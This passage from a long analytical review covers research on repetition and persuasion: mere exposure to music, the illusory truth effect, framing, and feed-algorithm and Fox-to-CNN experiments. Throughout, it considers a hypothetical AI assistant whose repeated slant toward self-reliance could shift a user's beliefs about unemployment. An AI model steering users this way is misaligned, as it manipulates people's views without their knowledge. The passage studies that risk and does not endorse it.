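Longer programmes tend to add even more influences besides exposure. Pace (2016) reports in *Music can reduce anti-dark-skin prejudice, study finds* that a cross-cultural music course reduced prejudice among young adolescents. Pupils on such a course hear unfamiliar songs repeatedly, but they also have a teacher who presents another culture as worth learning about and classmates learning the same thing.

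### AI-generated pictures of financial managers

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested whether AI-generated images could change a social judgement. They chose Stable Diffusion, a widely used program that generates images from text. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, about 85% of the results showed white men, well above the actual share of financial managers who are white men.

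The experiment had 100 participants. On each trial, they saw photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three groups (white, Asian and Black), and chose the one most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed the AI's pictures of financial managers, three at a time for a second and a half, and made the same kind of choice again. They chose the white man about 32% of the time before seeing the AI's pictures and about 38% of the time afterwards. People in a control condition, who looked at abstract fractal patterns instead, showed no such rise.

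The control rules out the possibility that repeating the task is enough to make people choose white men more often. It doesn't separate the effect of exposure from that of content, because fractals contain neither faces nor information about jobs. Seeing so many white men might have made any white man a more attractive choice, or people might have learned from the pictures what a financial manager is supposed to look like. A third group that saw the same faces labelled as bus drivers, for example, would help to decide between these explanations.

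Six extra choices in a hundred is a noticeable change for such brief viewing. But the before and after measurements came from a single session, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change would have lasted until the next day, let alone whether months of similar pictures would have added to it.

### Which way repetition pushes

The 2008 American presidential campaign is a better guide to change over months than any of these experiments. Seth Goldman, whose study Lewis (2012) summarises, used surveys that questioned the same nationally representative sample repeatedly during the campaign. He proposed that the many images of Barack Obama and his family contradicted negative stereotypes and changed the mix of Black people whom white Americans saw in the media. He found that prejudice among white Americans fell over those months. However, Goldman could not randomly assign people to see or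 avoid the campaign, and the images came with speeches, debates and news coverage, so any effect can't be attributed to repeated exposure to the images alone.

Repeated exposure therefore seems most likely to weaken a stereotype when people keep encountering members of the group who don't fit it, or at least encounter them without anything negative being said or shown about them. It is likely to entrench a stereotype when the group appears with the same trait every time, as the portraits did with crimes and white men did with financial management. Underrepresenting a group may have a similar effect, although there is less evidence for this.

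The bookkeeper's assistant could strengthen or weaken her stereotype of unemployed people. If the unemployed people in its examples always lack skills, she may become quite comfortable with the subject but surer that people without jobs lack skills, much as the women in Michigan found the "criminals" better looking and less honest. If the examples include an engineer whose factory closed and a nurse who left work to look after her father, the same 180 mornings might weaken that belief. Counting how often the assistant mentions unemployment would not distinguish the two cases.

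## What did the studies of recommended music find?

People hold stereotypes about music as well as about groups, for instance that all electronic music is fast party music. Porcaro and colleagues tested whether recommendations could change such beliefs and make people more willing to listen. They followed participants for 12 weeks, which is rare in research on recommender systems, the software that picks what people hear, watch or read next.

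### One hour of music in 12 weeks

Porcaro and colleagues recruited 110 people aged 18 to 42 from Portugal, Italy and Spain through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research. All of them used Spotify and listened to music for at least an hour a day. The researchers left out people who listened to electronic music very often or who recognised many of its artists and genres in a test.

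Participants filled in a questionnaire at the start, then listened to whatever they liked for four weeks. For the next four weeks, they heard a three-minute mix every weekday, made up of 45-second excerpts from four tracks. They received no music in the last four weeks, and then answered the questionnaire again. Over the 12 weeks, the 20 mixes added up to one hour of music.

Participants also chose to listen to electronic music on their own. The 66 people with usable Spotify records played an average of 1,479 tracks over the 12 weeks, 56 of them electronic. At three minutes a track, that is almost three hours, so the mixes made up only about a quarter of the electronic music these listeners heard.

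Porcaro and colleagues put 55 people in a varied group, which heard 20 mixes, each from a different genre, such as ambient, techno or video-game music. The other 55 heard only trance, a danceable style with few acoustic instruments and little singing. The researchers assigned people so that both groups were similarly open to electronic music and similarly familiar with it. Everyone in a group got the same mixes, whereas a streaming service would adapt to each listener's reactions. After excluding people who had missed too many sessions or questionnaires, they analysed 94 people, 45 from the varied group and 49 from the trance group.

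### What the questionnaire measured

Participants answered the questionnaire six times: at the start, after each of the four weeks of listening, and at the end. To measure openness, the researchers asked participants whether they would be open to an hour of electronic music once a month, once a fortnight, once a week, twice a week and every day. Each yes added a point, so someone who would accept an hour a week but no more scored 3 out of 5.

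This scale measures willingness to listen, not liking. As Porcaro and colleagues acknowledge, somebody with broad tastes might agree to an hour a day of electronic music, and also to an hour of classical music or rock. Even a clear rise in openness would therefore be only indirect evidence of a mere exposure effect.

Porcaro and colleagues measured implicit association with a sorting task like the bookkeeper's, using the names of eight electronic genres, including dubstep, techno and vaporwave. Scores above zero indicate a favourable association and those below zero an unfavourable one. Nobody told participants which genre they were hearing in the sessions, so a person could come to enjoy the strange, slow mix in the second week and still have no feelings about the word "electroacoustic". The researchers suspect that most of the genre names remained just labels for many participants.

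The stereotype part had 16 questions. Eight asked whether people would listen to electronic music during particular activities, such as running or studying. Four were about the music's tempo, danceability, and use of acoustic instruments and singing. The last four were about the artists' gender, skin colour, age and origin.

### What changed

The table gives the main results. Each *p* is the probability that chance alone would produce at least that large a change since the start. The figures for openness and implicit association combine both groups.

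| Measure | Start | After the 20 sessions | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, median (0 to 5) | 4 | 4 (*p* = .10) | 4 (*p* = .16) |
| Implicit association, median (0 is neutral) | 0.07 | 0.01 (*p* = .02) | 0.02 (*p* = .05) |
| Would run to electronic music, trance group | 62% | 76% | 76% |
| Would run to electronic music, varied group | 73% | 66% | 68% |
| Think acoustic instruments are rare in it, varied group | 79% | about 50% | about 50% |
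| Think acoustic instruments are rare in it, trance group | – | little change | little change |

Openness rose slightly during the sessions, although the median stayed at 4. A randomly chosen score from after the sessions was higher than a randomly chosen score from the start in about 54% of cases, where 50% would mean no change. For scores that follow a bell curve, that corresponds to roughly 0.14 SD, about a quarter of the average effect in Bornstein's review of mere-exposure experiments. Four weeks later the figure was 52%, or about 0.07 SD.

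In the preprint, Porcaro and colleagues reported a *p* of .05 for the rise in openness after the sessions. In the published version it is .10, because they corrected for multiple tests. The rise at follow-up has a *p* of .16, and they conclude that openness fades quickly once the music stops. That may be true, but they didn't test whether openness was lower at follow-up than after the sessions, and a drop from 54% to 52% could easily be chance.

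Implicit associations became slightly less favourable, moving towards neutral, whereas the mere-exposure effect would suggest a rise. Porcaro and colleagues describe the change as listeners losing both positive and negative attachments to electronic music, which fits the trance group fairly well. The share of that group with a roughly neutral score grew from 39% to 52%, while the positive and negative shares both shrank. In the varied group, however, the negative share rose from 18% to 29% and the positive share fell from 40% to 26%. Porcaro and colleagues attribute the steeper fall in this group to uneven dropout, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

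The sorting task also gives unstable results. The correlation between participants' first scores and their scores four or more weeks later was only about 0.3, so one score is a poor predictor of the next. Participants did the task six times, and practice alone might have made them respond more evenly to the two pairings.

Only 4 of the 16 answers used to measure stereotypes changed reliably: those about running, shopping, acoustic instruments and the age of artists. Without a correction for the number of questions, about one of the 16 would seem to change by chance at the usual threshold of .05. Participants thought that the artists were mostly white men under 40 from rich countries, and of these beliefs, only the one about age changed reliably. This is unsurprising, because the sessions included no information about who had made the music.

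The answers about acoustic instruments are the study's best evidence that people revised a belief. These answers changed mainly in the varied group, and the two groups differed reliably afterwards. The varied group had heard electroacoustic music, which uses acoustic instruments, while trance rarely does. The answers about running fit the same pattern. People who heard only high-energy trance became more inclined to run to electronic music, and people who heard 20 genres became slightly less inclined. In both cases, participants seem to have updated their idea of the genre from the content of what they heard rather than through mere exposure.

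Variety had its clearest effect on curiosity. After each session, participants could open a playlist of the full tracks, without being paid to. In a typical session, 15 people in the varied group did so, compared with 9 in the trance group. Some people in the varied group opened the playlist even after mixes that most of the group disliked. The trance group liked its mixes slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. People can evidently want to find out more about music they don't enjoy, so curiosity isn't a reliable measure of liking here either. Playlist use fell in both groups as the sessions went on.

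### How well the data support the conclusions

Porcaro and colleagues write in their summary that exposure to certain levels of diversity "may be responsible for long-term impacts on listeners' attitudes". The data on openness and implicit association give little support for this claim.

Everyone in the study received electronic music, so there was no control group to rule out other causes of change between May and July 2022. Participants might have gone to more parties as summer began, or become more interested in electronic music because they kept answering questions about it.

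The researchers could fairly compare only the varied and trance groups, and they found no reliable difference between them in openness or implicit association. Between the start and the follow-up, openness rose by 0.1 points more in the varied group than in the trance group. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.6 points on the six-step scale, so variety could have either raised or lowered openness relative to trance. The study was too small to settle the matter. Porcaro and colleagues had aimed for about 50 people per group, which would usually reveal a medium-sized difference (by convention, 0.5 standard deviations) but would often miss a smaller one.

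They also based that plan on a significance threshold of .10 instead of the usual .05, which they considered acceptable for an exploratory study. The rise in openness after the sessions just about passes at that threshold, which produces a false alarm in one of every ten tests where nothing has changed.

The tests for openness and implicit association were also one-sided, meaning that they counted change in only one direction. This is reasonable when researchers have chosen the direction in advance, but Porcaro and colleagues chose theirs after looking at the averages. The choice is easy to defend for openness, since earlier research on exposure would have suggested a rise anyway, but harder to defend for implicit association, which fell. Counting changes in both directions would roughly double the *p* values, to about .20 for openness after the sessions and .10 for implicit association at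 follow-up.

Many participants had little room to become more open to electronic music. Porcaro and colleagues describe it as a genre that participants neither knew well nor particularly liked, yet the median openness score at the start was 4 out of 5. At least half of the participants were therefore already willing to hear an hour of it twice a week, and anyone who started at 5 could not rise. The researchers point out that people who dislike electronic music are less likely to sign up for a month of it, even if they are paid. Only two participants started at zero, one in each group. The one in the varied group became more open and the one in the trance group did not, but two people are too few to support a conclusion.

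Dropout makes another result look stronger than it is. The share of less open listeners, those scoring from 0 to 2, fell from 27% to 14% in the varied group and from 24% to 18% in the trance group. Those percentages correspond to 24 of 94 people at the start and 14 of 86 at the end. If all eight people who dropped out had been less open listeners, the number among the remaining 86 would have fallen only from 16 to 14. The real fall was probably somewhere between that and the fall from 24 to 14. The tests in the table avoid this problem because they compare each person with themselves.

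Looking back, participants reported much larger changes. In a survey at the end of the study, they rated how open they had been to electronic music before it and how open they were now. The averages were 2.94 and 3.48 on a five-point scale, a difference of about 0.4 SD. Their openness scores from the start and end of the study differed by only about 0.07 SD. The questions were not identical, but after weeks on a music study, participants may well have underestimated how open they used to be.

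The answers about one belief in the survey make faulty memory look even more likely. Both groups reported that they had once agreed strongly that electronic music is mostly fast and energetic, and that they now agreed less. The trance group's average fell from 4.15 to 3.69, even though they had spent the month listening to high-energy music. But participants' answers about tempo in the questionnaires they filled in during the study had not changed reliably.

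Finally, the listening conditions were unusual. The researchers paid participants and asked them to find a quiet place and immerse themselves in the music. Porcaro and colleagues think this may have raised openness more than hearing music in a shop or an office would have. It may also have made participants want to be encouraging. One wrote to thank the researchers for "a good opportunity to learn about this musical genre".

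### The same genre or the same track

Porcaro and colleagues used software to find the three tracks that sounded most like a given track, and combined the four into a mix. They chose one mix from each genre for the varied group and 20 trance mixes for the trance group. Unlike most mere-exposure experiments, the study was not designed to repeat identical items.

The paper doesn't state whether any track appeared in more than one mix. Some may have, especially in the trance group. The collection held at most ten tracks from each of 15 kinds of trance, so the 80 places had to be filled from no more than 150 tracks, and two sets from the same part of the collection might share a neighbouring track. Even then, a listener would have heard the track a few times over a month, not 10 or 20 times.

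Participants' ratings suggest that they noticed little repetition. In almost every session, more people called the music unfamiliar than familiar. The exception was a session with a trance mix that included a remix of a well-known song by the group ATC, which people presumably already knew.

The study therefore mainly tests whether people come to like a category more as they encounter new examples of it. This is closer to a recurring emphasis in an assistant's answers than hearing the same tune 20 times would be. It is also a more demanding kind of mere exposure, because liking has to spread from the examples to the genre. If it did spread, the effect was too small for this study to detect reliably.

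Porcaro and colleagues found that mixes that seemed more familiar also got better ratings, with correlations of 0.55 in the varied group and 0.72 in the trance group. They take this as evidence that familiarity leads to liking, but they did not vary how familiar the music was. A catchy, conventional track may sound familiar on first hearing and be pleasant for the same reason.

### Forty plays of a new song

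Streaming records do contain repeated plays of the same song. *Discovery Dynamics* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2022) used records from Deezer, a music-streaming service, to follow people's interest in recently released songs. The study covered the 124 tracks on seven albums released on 19 November 2021, including Adele's *30*. About 125,000 people had started one of these tracks at least 40 times within two months.

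For each play, the researchers recorded whether the person listened for at least 30 seconds. Someone who skips a song sooner presumably isn't in the mood for it. The share who kept listening rose over the first plays, peaked and then slowly fell. The pooled experiments of Montoya and colleagues had not shown this inverted U for sound.

To locate the peak, Sguerra and colleagues fitted a curve for interest after *x* plays:

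interest = 0.7952 + 0.0048x − 0.0002x²

Using the same rule as for the earlier liking formula, interest peaks at 0.0048 / (2 × 0.0002) = 12 plays, where it is 0.7952 + 0.0576 − 0.0288 = 0.824. It returns to 0.7952 after 24 plays and falls to 0.667 after 40. Because the published coefficients are rounded, the exact peak could be anywhere from about 10 to 16 plays.

These values are scores on a hidden scale, not probabilities of listening. The model assumes that a person keeps listening when their interest, plus random variation that follows a bell curve, is above zero. A score of zero therefore means a 50% chance of listening, and higher scores mean higher chances. On the fitted curve, the chance of listening for 30 seconds is about 78.9% on the second play, 79.5% on the twelfth and 74.8% on the fortieth. The rise is only about half a percentage point, but with over nine million plays, even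 a rise that small can be statistically clear. The later fall is almost five points. These percentages are approximate, because Sguerra and colleagues note that the real rise and fall are not symmetrical and the curve doesn't fit them perfectly.

For comparison, they looked at 30 classic rock albums, including *Nevermind* and *The Dark Side of the Moon*, which most listeners probably knew already. Interest in these albums declined from the beginning. The fitted curve put the peak at minus 32 plays, an impossible count, but one that makes sense if interest had risen long before the listening data began. Among new songs, interest in four tracks from Adele's album peaked after different numbers of plays, perhaps because some sounded more like what her fans were used to.

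### Why the listeners were mostly fans

The Deezer analysis included only people who kept coming back to the music, so its curve describes how interest develops in them. Someone who tried Adele's album on release day and gave up on the opening track after six plays would be left out, while someone who played that track 40 times before the middle of January would be included. Sguerra and colleagues say the users in the analysis were mostly fans of the artists.

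Because of the requirement, everyone in the sample contributes to every point on the curve, so the rise can't result from bored listeners dropping out. But the requirement also excludes people whose interest fell quickly, and including them would probably have flattened or removed the rise.

A follow-up, *Ex2Vec* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2023), supports that suspicion. It examined songs released in August 2022 and grouped the records by how many times in total a person had played a song, from 5 to 50. People got through at least 80% of the song on about 62% of first plays, whether they went on to play it often or seldom. After that, interest rose and then fell for songs that people played 17 times or more in total, and the peak was higher for songs with more total plays. For songs that people played 5 to 16 times, interest fell with exposure.

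If repetition alone raised interest, interest should also have risen over the first few plays in that last group. More likely, people kept playing the songs they were starting to like and gave up on the rest, so the number of plays would partly be a result of rising interest. The differences between groups can't all be due to some people being more patient than others, because many users appear in several groups, having played one song eight times and another 40.

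The Deezer records show that interest in a new song can rise and then fade within two months, but they can't establish how much of the rise came from repetition, because listeners chose when to play or skip songs. An experiment could settle the question by assigning songs at random and requiring people to hear each one a set number of times.

The two-month limit also affects the result. Sguerra and colleagues didn't use a longer period partly because people forget songs between plays, which might delay boredom. Someone who hears a song 40 times over a year could reach the peak later than the twelfth play, or never tire of the song.

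### Steering people towards a new genre

A nudge is a design choice that makes one option easier or more prominent without removing the others, so it falls between assigned mixes and free choice. Liang and Willemsen tested nudges in a six-week experiment with more than 300 people, who used a tool for exploring musical genres in four sessions. Each person picked a genre, and the tool opened with a playlist that leaned either towards the person's existing taste or towards music typical of the genre. The person could then move away from that starting point.

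Porcaro and colleagues report that Liang and Willemsen found such design choices can encourage people to explore distant genres in both the short and long term. This is useful evidence that a default can affect what people listen to beyond a single session, but weaker evidence about mere exposure, because people chose the genre themselves and were presumably curious about it before they heard the first playlist. A default changes which songs a person hears as well as how often she hears them. If someone ends up enjoying jazz after six weeks, she may have grown used to the sound, or the tool may have led her to albums she would have loved on first hearing.

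## Does repeating a claim or a slant change what people believe?

Unlike trance music, most of what an assistant writes can be true or false. Repeating it could therefore affect the bookkeeper through the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe familiar statements. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, mostly with trivia.

Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino published the first experiment in 1977. They gave college students a list of 60 plausible statements and asked them to rate how sure they were that each was true, on a scale from 1 to 7. The students got a second list two weeks later and a third two weeks after that. Twenty statements appeared on all three lists, and the other 40 were new each time. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while ratings of the new ones stayed about the same. Repetition raised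 the ratings of both true statements (lithium is the lightest of all metals) and false ones (the capybara is the largest of the marsupials).

The usual explanation is processing fluency again, with people treating the ease of reading a familiar sentence as a sign of truth.

### Trivia, headlines and rewording

Repeating a claim makes it seem modestly more true to people. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, participants rated repeated statements 0.37 standard deviations higher for truth than new ones (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

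Rewording a claim doesn't seem to remove the effect of repetition, which matters because an assistant rarely repeats a sentence word for word. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.36 SD for exact repetition and 0.63 SD for statements reworded with the same meaning. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and only 16 of the 366 effects in the analysis came from reworded statements. Moons and Mackie, drawing on earlier research, had expected exact repetition to produce the strongest effect because it makes reading easiest, but this newer evidence doesn't support that.

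A reworded statement still makes the same claim, but the bookkeeper's assistant doesn't have to make the same claim twice. "You could retrain" and "you could move somewhere with more jobs" share an emphasis, but they are separate claims, and believing one gives her no particular reason to believe the other. Experiments on rewording therefore apply to an assistant that keeps restating a fact, and much less to one with a slant.

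Repeating a statement affects belief much less if people judge whether it is true when they first read it. The effect was 0.10 SD when they did so and 0.47 SD when they simply read the statement. For news headlines it was 0.17 SD. If the bookkeeper asks herself whether most people who retrain really find work, later repetitions should affect her belief much less. She is more likely to ask that about the main point of an answer than about a passing remark.

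Nearly all of these studies also had each person judge repeated and new statements side by side. Only five effects came from studies where one group judged repeated statements and another judged new ones. Their average was 0.17 SD, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61. Comparing separate groups is closer to comparing users of two different assistants, but five effects are too few to say much about it.

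### From the second reading to the twenty-seventh

Most experiments repeat a statement only once or twice, so they are a poor guide to the effect of daily exposure over six months. In the second experiment of *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021), people read trivia statements up to 27 times in a session of a little over an hour. A week later, they rated those statements and some new ones from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful).

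| Times read a week earlier | Average truth rating |
|---|---|
| Never | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.26 |
| 9 | 4.78 |
| 18 | 4.72 |
| 27 | 4.87 |

Half of the gain came from the first reading, and almost all of the rest came from the next eight. The last 18 readings added 0.09 points, which could easily be chance. The sample was small because only 57 of the 100 people who finished the first session stayed and passed the attention checks. But an earlier experiment with up to nine readings gave a similar curve.

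*The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, by Fazio, Pillai and Patel, tested repetition in conditions closer to ordinary life than reading a fact about giraffes 27 times in an hour. For 15 days in May 2020, 435 American participants received five text messages a day, each with a piece of trivia, and replied with how interesting they found it. On day 16, they rated how true the statements were, from 1 to 6. Some statements were new to them, and they had now seen others 2, 4, 8 or 16 times.

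Belief rose with the logarithm of the number of viewings, as Zajonc had found for liking. Fazio and colleagues estimated that each unit of the natural logarithm added 0.25 points, so a statement that people had seen 16 times scored about 0.7 points higher than one they had seen once. True and false statements gained equally. Showing the messages on consecutive days or several days apart made no detectable difference, but the consecutive messages were also the most recent, which could have hidden an advantage of spacing.

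If that curve continued beyond 16 exposures and the bookkeeper saw the same claim on all 180 mornings, more than half of her gain in belief would come in the first 16 mornings.

Fazio and colleagues also simulated memory to work out why the gains shrink. Their program stores a partial copy of a statement at every reading. To rate a statement, it compares the statement with all the stored copies and gives a higher rating if the match is stronger than for the other statements. The simulated ratings didn't fit the real curve when every copy was equally good. They fitted much better when the program stored later copies less faithfully, as though people paid less attention to something they had already read. Other mechanisms might produce the same curve, but simply accumulating familiarity does not. An assistant that words a claim differently each day might hold attention for longer, but the experiment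 couldn't test this because it repeated identical text messages.

### How quickly it fades

Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, measured how long the effect of one reading lasts. Participants in the United Kingdom read 64 trivia statements once and sorted them by topic. They rated the truth of 16 of these and 16 new ones immediately, then did the same with different sets after a day, a week and a month. On a seven-point scale, they rated the repeated statements as truer than the new ones by an average of 0.68 points immediately, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. The one-month difference, about 0.1 SD, was still statistically distinguishable from zero among the 567 people in the analysis.

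The effect of a single reading on belief is still detectable after a month, but most of it is gone by then. Someone whose assistant repeats the claim every morning reads it again before the last effect has faded, so the decline matters mainly if they stop using the assistant or it stops making the claim. The experiment tested only single readings, so it doesn't show how fast belief declines after dozens of them.

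Henderson and colleagues chose statements that people were unsure about, and they warn that their result may not extend to subjects people already hold strong beliefs about. Many people hold such beliefs about unemployment.

### Believing a claim and backing a policy

Trivia experiments test beliefs about facts. Political attitudes also include views about what should be done, and a factual belief determines those views only in combination with other beliefs and values. If the bookkeeper became convinced that most people who retrain find work within a year, she could conclude that the government should pay for more retraining, or that it should pay less in benefits because people can manage. She could also decide that the figure has no bearing on what the state owes people out of work.

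A rough calculation shows how much smaller the effect on her policy views could be than the effect on her beliefs. Suppose a 1 SD rise in her belief about retraining would raise her support for benefit cuts by 0.2 SD. Repetition that raised the belief by 0.37 SD would then raise her support by about 0.07 SD. The 0.2 is invented, but the true figure is probably well below 1, because people have many reasons for the policies they favour. The 0.37 is probably too high, since it comes mostly from statements that people had no opinion about.

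Repetition can affect belief in statements with political content. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports that people who accept climate science found claims against it truer if they had seen them before. Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, ran three experiments with 552 people to see whether the effect extends to opinions. Repetition made social and political opinions seem truer, as it did facts, when people first sorted the statements by topic. But they found no evidence of the effect for opinions when people first had to decide whether each statement was a fact or an opinion. Repetition even lowered the truth ratings of general opinions that people had recognised as opinions.

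This suggests that a slant has more influence when it reads like information. If the assistant wrote "I think people should rely on themselves", the bookkeeper would recognise this as an opinion and could discount it. She wouldn't see an opinion in a list of steps she can take, although the choice of steps reflects one.

Repetition can move belief and moral judgment in opposite directions. When Pillai and colleagues (2023) repeatedly showed people descriptions of wrongdoing, the descriptions came to seem truer, but the acts seemed less wrong. If an assistant often mentioned that some employers cheat laid-off staff out of their final pay, a user might grow surer that it happens and less angry about it. Researchers who measured only the user's belief would miss the drop in anger.

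Trivia experiments may understate an assistant's influence because participants have no reason to believe a sentence just because it appears in a quiz, where half the statements may be false. The bookkeeper has some reason to believe an assistant that has been right about her pension. But that is trust in the source, which can affect what she believes the first time she reads a claim, without any repetition.

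### Repeating an argument

Repetition can backfire when people see that somebody is trying to persuade them. In 1979, the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty played students a persuasive message one, three or five times in a row. Agreement was higher after three hearings than after one, and lower again after five. When the students listed their thoughts, they raised fewer objections after three hearings than after one, and more again after five. Their memory for the arguments kept improving, so forgetting can't explain the drop in agreement. A few hearings probably helped students take in the arguments, and more gave them time to get bored and find fault.

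Other research on repeated messages fits this pattern. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback, who gave people a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The claim that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations appeared one, three, five or seven times. Repetition seemed to directly increase belief in the claim, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them and trust the speaker less, which reduced their belief. Hassan and Barber also cite a meta-analysis in which attitudes improved over about the first ten exposures to an advertisement and then worsened.

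The bookkeeper's assistant differs from all of these because it repeats its emphasis over months, in new words, inside answers she asked for. She is therefore less likely to become bored or suspicious. But if she notices the pattern, she may reinterpret many earlier answers as attempts to steer her, and their number would then count against the assistant.

### Repeated and competing frames

Experiments on news frames are closer to the bookkeeper's case than experiments with a fixed message are, because they vary the emphasis of a story. In 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested whether repeating a frame makes it more powerful, using the issues of urban growth management and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. The quality of a frame, roughly how relevant and convincing people found it, mattered more than how often they saw it. An opposing frame changed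 the influence of framing but didn't eliminate it.

Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese (2011) showed people a framed news story and found that it still influenced their opinions up to two weeks later. But when Chong and Druckman (2010) spread competing messages over days or weeks, most people's opinions followed the most recent message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. First opinions held up better among people who had weighed the information carefully as it came in.

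These results suggest that repetition may matter less because its effects add up than because it keeps one frame recent. If so, the assistant's emphasis on self-reliance would influence the bookkeeper more than a newspaper series she read in March, but only until she heard about public help from another source. The difference would also be smaller if she thought hard about unemployment benefits at the start and settled on a view.

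### Three months of a different feed

A few teams have tested what happens when people's whole supply of information changes for weeks, which laboratory experiments can't show. They randomly changed what people saw on social media or television.

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced some users' usual Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. The experiment lasted three months and included more than 20,000 people on each platform. People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and the political content they saw changed substantially, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not change detectably. In a companion experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users, researchers cut posts from politically like-minded sources by roughly a third for three months and again found no measurable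 effect on attitudes.

These null results matter because the samples were large enough to detect small effects and the period was longer than in most experiments. They are easy to over-interpret, though, because everyone had used the ordinary feed for years before the experiment began. The experiment therefore tested whether taking the feed away reverses its effects. If the feed had already changed people's attitudes, switching it off for three months might change little.

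### Switching an algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and off. X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that also included posts from other accounts. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds for seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. About a quarter of the final sample of 4,965 people had been using the chronological feed before the study, and the rest had been using the algorithmic one.

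The table shows the average effect, in standard deviations, of being assigned to switch, compared with similar users who stayed where they were. A positive number means a more conservative view, except in the last two rows.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| All questions on policy and current news | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
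| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Use of and engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |

Switching on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except partisanship, while switching off had no significant effects. The group that switched off was about three times as large as the group that switched on, so a small sample can't explain its null results.

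People who switched to the algorithm were 7.4 percentage points more likely to have a negative view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations of Trump unacceptable. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats hardly moving, although Gauthier and colleagues had too few participants to test this reliably.

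The two feeds differed only slightly in political slant. About 17% of posts on the algorithmic feed were conservative, compared with 15% on the chronological one, and 33% were liberal, compared with 32%. The share from news organisations differed much more, at 11% on the algorithmic feed and 27% on the chronological one, while posts from political activists were more common on the algorithmic feed. It is therefore hard to say whether people responded to more conservative posts, to fewer news reports, or to more persuasive and entertaining writers.

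People who switched to the algorithm also started following new accounts. About 12% of them followed a conservative account at the end, against 8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so their influence continues after the algorithm is switched off. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect, both on X and in the earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Another explanation they can't rule out is that people who had chosen the chronological feed differ from other users in some unmeasured way, such as wanting more control, and respond differently to the same posts.

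An assistant has no list of followed accounts, so its slant can't have a lasting effect in this way. The bookkeeper might still pick up habits that outlast the slant, for instance by signing up for a newsletter on self-employment that the assistant recommended.

### From Fox to CNN

The largest change in people's media diet came in a television experiment by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla. They recruited regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, and paid some of them to watch CNN, whose coverage is more favourable to Democrats. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, 304 of the 763 viewers got $15 an hour to watch CNN instead of Fox in September 2020, and they watched it for an average of 5.8 hours a week. The other 459 carried on as before. The experiment lasted 30 days, according to Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight*, so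 the paid viewers watched an average of about 25 hours of CNN each.

According to Columbia Journalism Review, the participants reported watching 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% of them identified as Republican. Yet the month of watching CNN changed some of their factual beliefs, their views of Trump and their support for at least one policy. They became about six percentage points more likely to believe that many foreign countries had controlled the coronavirus better than the United States, and about seven points more likely to support voting by mail.

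Broockman and Kalla explain the changes by what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which a channel reports or omits information according to whether it helps the channel's side. Viewers who switched heard about things that Fox had barely covered, and on this account their attitudes changed because of what they learned. *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the version published in 2025, likewise points to sustained exposure to new information.

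The researchers paid the CNN group and quizzed it regularly on what it had watched, so these viewers probably watched more closely than ordinary ones. People who use an AI assistant aren't quizzed about its slant, so applying the result to them calls for some caution.

### What separates the cases that moved attitudes

Attitudes changed after 30 days of CNN and seven weeks of X's algorithm, but not after three months of altered feeds on Facebook and Instagram, so length of exposure doesn't explain the difference. Small samples don't explain the null results either, because the Facebook and Instagram experiments had the largest samples.

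The results divide better by whether people received something they hadn't been getting before. The Fox viewers heard news on CNN that Fox had omitted, and the X users who switched the algorithm on saw posts from writers they had never followed. The Facebook and Instagram users mostly saw a different selection of posts from sources they already knew. The direction of the change may matter too. CNN and X's algorithm each pushed most participants the same way, whereas a chronological feed on Facebook has no single political direction, so any effects on different users could have cancelled out. But such cancelling can't explain the companion experiment, which showed everyone less content from their own side.

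The effect also depends on the type of attitude. Views on current events and particular policies shifted, but party loyalty among X users did not. For *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2020), Ro'ee Levy randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to conservative or liberal news outlets. The offers changed which news sites people visited, and news from the other side made people less hostile to the opposing party, but Levy found no evidence that it changed their political opinions.

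None of the field experiments isolates the effect of repetition the way Fazio and colleagues' text messages did. People in the CNN and X experiments may have changed their minds in the first few days, when the information was new, and the following weeks may only have reminded them of it.

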